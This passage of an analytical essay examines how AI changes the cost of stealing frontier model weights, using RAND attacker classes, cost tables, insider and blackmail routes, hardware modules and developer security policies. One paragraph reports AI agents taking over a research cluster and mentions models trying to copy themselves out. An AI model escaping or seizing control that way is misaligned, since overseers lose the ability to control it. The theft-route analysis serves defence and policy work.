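| Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With AI, a lone professional scores within a point of a 2024 criminal group on the first three routes but gains nothing on the last four. Criminal groups were already within a point of a state on the first three, so AI mainly helps them stockpile zero-days. They also gain a little on door systems and job applications, which depend partly on software and deception.

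The criminal groups' scores of 3 for direct physical access and 4 for extortion probably reflect the disgruntled employees in that class. An outside gang may have little more chance of getting past a guarded door than a lone professional (OC2). With AI, it may attack code almost as well as a state operation while its chance of getting in physically stays close to OC2's.

In 2024 hardly any real attacker matched the whole OC3 column, because the hacking skill was mostly found in criminal gangs and the access belonged to employees. An angry engineer with a valid badge and an AI coding agent now has much of both.

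An AI model that acts on its own fits the scale even less well. The OpenAI agents that took over a research cluster in July 2026 had strong hacking skills and an insider's position, but no money for bribes and nobody to break in physically. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of detailed requirements for the top security level, classifies models that try to copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider. It leaves measures specific to that threat to later versions.

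### What a security level still tells a developer

RAND placed each protective measure at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on the route it blocks. RAND also relied on expert advice and did not apply this rule mechanically. If a score rises from 1 to 2, the measure should move down a level. On the estimates above, protection against hacked door systems and planted job candidates would move from SL4 to SL3. A rise from 2 to 4 would not move a measure, even though the attacker's chance of success would go from around 30% to around 70%.

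A developer that claims SL3 may mean that it has carried out the measures on the SL3 list, or that it can probably stop ten professionals with $1 million. Completing the list was supposed to be enough to stop them. With AI, the same ten people can do more with the same money, so a company could complete the list and still fail to stop them. RAND defines the attacker classes by resources and uses names such as "crime syndicates" only as examples. On that reading, the ten people are still OC3 and the SL3 list needs more measures.

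Separate levels for hacking, people and buildings would give a developer more information than a single number. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. It had a smaller version of this problem when it put gangs and employees in one class, and solved it by including the measures needed against both in SL3. Dean split the scale by what the thief wants. In his forecast for December 2026, the leading US company reaches level 3 for protecting weights but only level 2 for algorithmic secrets.

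### How many hackers an AI replaces

Dean's April 2025 forecast estimates how many top professionals an AI could replace on 95% of hacking tasks of a given length, by working either faster or more cheaply. These estimates can be compared with the team sizes in the attacker classes.

| Date | Top hackers replaced, day-long tasks | Top hackers replaced, month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 3 | Fewer than 1 |
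| April 2027 | 15 | Fewer than 1 |
| August 2027 | 250 | 10 |

These figures are for the best model inside the leading US company. An OC4 operation has about 100 people for a year. If the August 2027 figures were right and a ten-person gang had such a model, the gang would have more hacking labour than an OC4 operation for short tasks, but only about twice its own labour for long ones. It would still have only ten people for work that must be done in person.

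Dean forecast that by December 2026 an AI would complete half of the hacking tasks that take a team of five experts five hours, which is at most 25 hours of individual work. By May 2026 Mythos Preview was finishing AISI's 20-hour simulated network in more than half of its attempts. That is only one test, but it suggests that AI is progressing at or slightly ahead of the forecast pace. The forecast jump between April and August 2027 deserves much less weight, because Dean derived it by assuming that AI will by then be speeding up AI research 25-fold.

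Dean's central prediction, that China steals the leading US model's weights in early 2027, is not yet due. He assumed that Chinese companies would be about six months behind. The US government recently estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, and a smaller gap makes theft less rewarding. Dean also cites a poll at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, where 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030. Attendees were probably more worried than most security specialists, and the poll did not cover which route the thief would take.

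Criminal groups would get such tools later than states, as costs fall and openly available models catch up. A gang that wanted an agent to run for weeks would also have to rent computers, pay for them without revealing itself, and replace them whenever a provider shut them down. AI can help with all of this, but each of these tasks gives defenders a chance to interfere that they don't have when a person walks out with a drive.

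### The cheapest open route

A thief who can choose among routes pays the price of the cheapest one:

*C* = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the costs of the separate routes. The following prices are invented.

| Situation | Hacking | Recruiting an insider | Entering the building | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $3 million | $2 million | $6 million | Insider, $2 million |
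| AI helps the attacker | $0.3 million | $2 million | $6 million | Hacking, $0.3 million |
| AI then hardens the software | $8 million | $2 million | $6 million | Insider, $2 million |

A criminal group with $1 million can afford the theft only in the second row. A state operation with $10 million can afford it in all three rows, and only its route changes. Raising the cost of hacking from $3 million to $8 million makes the company no safer from the state, which recruits an insider in both cases.

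Concluding from the second row that the gated routes hardly matter for now assumes that a software-only path leads all the way to the weights and that the company's software stays weak. If both are true, a thief in another country can take the weights without facing guards or vetting. The Hugging Face breach shows that agents can get far into a real company without an accomplice, but it doesn't show that they can steal a frontier developer's weights. RAND doubted in 2024 that standard solutions could defend an internet-connected system against a determined state.

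The third row leads to the opposite conclusion. If defenders use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them, determined states will turn to insiders, suppliers and physical access to buildings, while criminals will mostly give up or choose another victim. This depends on companies installing fixes quickly and controlling all the software that matters. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, which hardening the company's own code would not have fixed. A patch for the flaw had existed for more than two years (RAND gives the case).

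States may already find it easy to use insiders. In a second poll that Dean reports, ten participants put the chance of at least one foreign spy or coerced person among 200 top researchers on a US government project at 51%, even after screening. If each researcher were equally and independently likely to be compromised, the chance would be about 0.36% per person, and about 7% that a group of 20 included at least one. The real chance for those 20 would probably be higher, because a spy service would concentrate on them.

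Which conclusion applies may depend on which copy of the weights a thief targets. A model offered to the public has to stay connected to the internet, so cheaper hacking still threatens it directly. The network in Thiergart and colleagues' draft is used for training, research and internal work, and has no outside connection. They expect a company close to automating AI research to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. To steal a model kept on such a network, a thief needs a person, a supplier or a device inside.

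### Hacking in the service of a break-in

An attacker can use one route to make another cheaper. The table of prices doesn't show this because it treats the routes as alternatives. RAND's scores also leave it out, since they rate each route in isolation and not the skill of combining them. Hackers who get into ordinary office systems can learn who is on duty, copy badge data, and read staff records and private messages. These systems don't hold weights, so a company may guard them less carefully.

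States are best placed to use such material. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them. The background-check forms asked about debts, foreign relatives and drug use. US officials blamed China, whose intelligence officers could use the records to choose whom to approach.

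AI is most useful in these mixed operations when the limiting step is getting information. Blackmail is therefore the mixed operation most open to criminals, who can threaten an employee from abroad once a model has found a secret in the stolen messages. Stolen badge data is less useful to them because somebody still has to use it at the door in person.

The rules in Thiergart and colleagues' draft would make that data even less useful, because a copied badge would get a burglar past only one of several checks. Every entrance to a protected zone would need a pair of interlocking doors, a check beyond the badge, and sensors that detect a second person following the first. At least two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present at all times, and everyone else would need an escort.

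The same rules make staff records more valuable to a spy. Two-person control works partly because an insider cannot easily predict which colleague will have to approve a request, and the US government guidance behind the draft suggests rotating the duty for this reason. An attacker who reads the rota knows whom to recruit and when. The draft also calls for interviews with candidates and their references for the most sensitive jobs, so the company would hold files much like those stolen in 2015. Keeping the rota and these files on the isolated network would protect both.

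### Moving the protection into hardware

If AI keeps finding flaws in software, one response is to put less software between the outside world and the weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways to improve AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a "secure weight module" eighth. Neither reached the top ten for cost-effectiveness, and government-supported background checks for staff with sensitive access came tenth on that list. The experts apparently thought hardware protection would be valuable but hard to build.

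The module would be a tamper-resistant box that stores the weights and does all the computing with them. Gekker and colleagues explain that confidential computing on ordinary processors relies on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose commands. It would accept a request and return text, with no command for reading out the weights. Because the module is simpler, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it work as intended. An AI that can find flaws in almost any large program would also have far less to search in the module.

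The module would be hard to build, because existing secure modules hold fairly simple chips that guard keys, whereas this one would need to hold roughly a whole AI processor. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production. Even then, competitors could still distill the model from the answers it sends out. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, which affects recommendations such as red-teaming and audits more than this one.

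Current AI chips also fall short of what Thiergart and colleagues want. They write that on Nvidia's Blackwell, keeping the machine's main software out of the chip's memory depends on a trusted part of the main processor. A thief might also leak the weights by combining several operations that are each permitted. In the draft, they therefore ask companies to involve chip makers years in advance.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two ways to tie weights more tightly to hardware. One uses tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint for each chip, so that the weights run correctly only on the matching chip. The more radical one builds the weights permanently into the transistors. A thief who wanted a working copy of such a model might have to steal chips, which AI does little to make easier.

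But these measures create new places to steal from. To build weights into chips, the company has to give them to the factory in some form, so the factory holds them too. Thiergart and colleagues' draft puts a physical limit on the data leaving the machines that hold weights, and requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted drives. This blocks the network route a hacker would use, but it means a courier carries a complete copy. The drive is useless without its key, so the people who hold the keys become targets.

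### Which attackers the developers name

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links protective measures to what a model can do. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, the April update raises the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These attackers are in OC3, but the standard is still below SL3. The company has in effect stopped relying on a single scale of security levels, because it added protection against particular attackers without adopting the next level.

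In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft, if a model became capable enough (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). It also promised to pause if it could not introduce them in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic now thinks some of these commitments, such as meeting a RAND security level, make sense only if competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The version in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

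The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy's third version as extending Anthropic's own security to cover threats from insiders. The policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and meet SL4, which covers standard state operations. Anthropic's own commitments are firmer, but they concern less capable attackers.

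The cheapest-route argument gives some support to Anthropic's reasoning. A thief who would accept any frontier model will target the least protected company, so one developer's expensive defences may only redirect the theft. The argument is less convincing if the thief wants the best model and Anthropic has it.

Gekker and colleagues cite OpenAI's call to extend trusted computing to AI chips. They see the same idea in a paper on confidential computing that Anthropic co-wrote and in Google DeepMind's requirements for its highest-risk models. None of the three specifies which attacker the technology has to stop. Encrypted memory restricts the software routes, but the cheap interposer attacks of 2025 undermined this protection when the attacker could open the server.

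A commitment to stop only non-state attackers leaves out the routes that RAND considered open only to states in 2024. These include planted job candidates, hacked door systems, side channels, and pressure on the company through its investors or business partners. The first two now seem open to criminals as well, so a company that promises to stop well-resourced criminals should protect itself against both.
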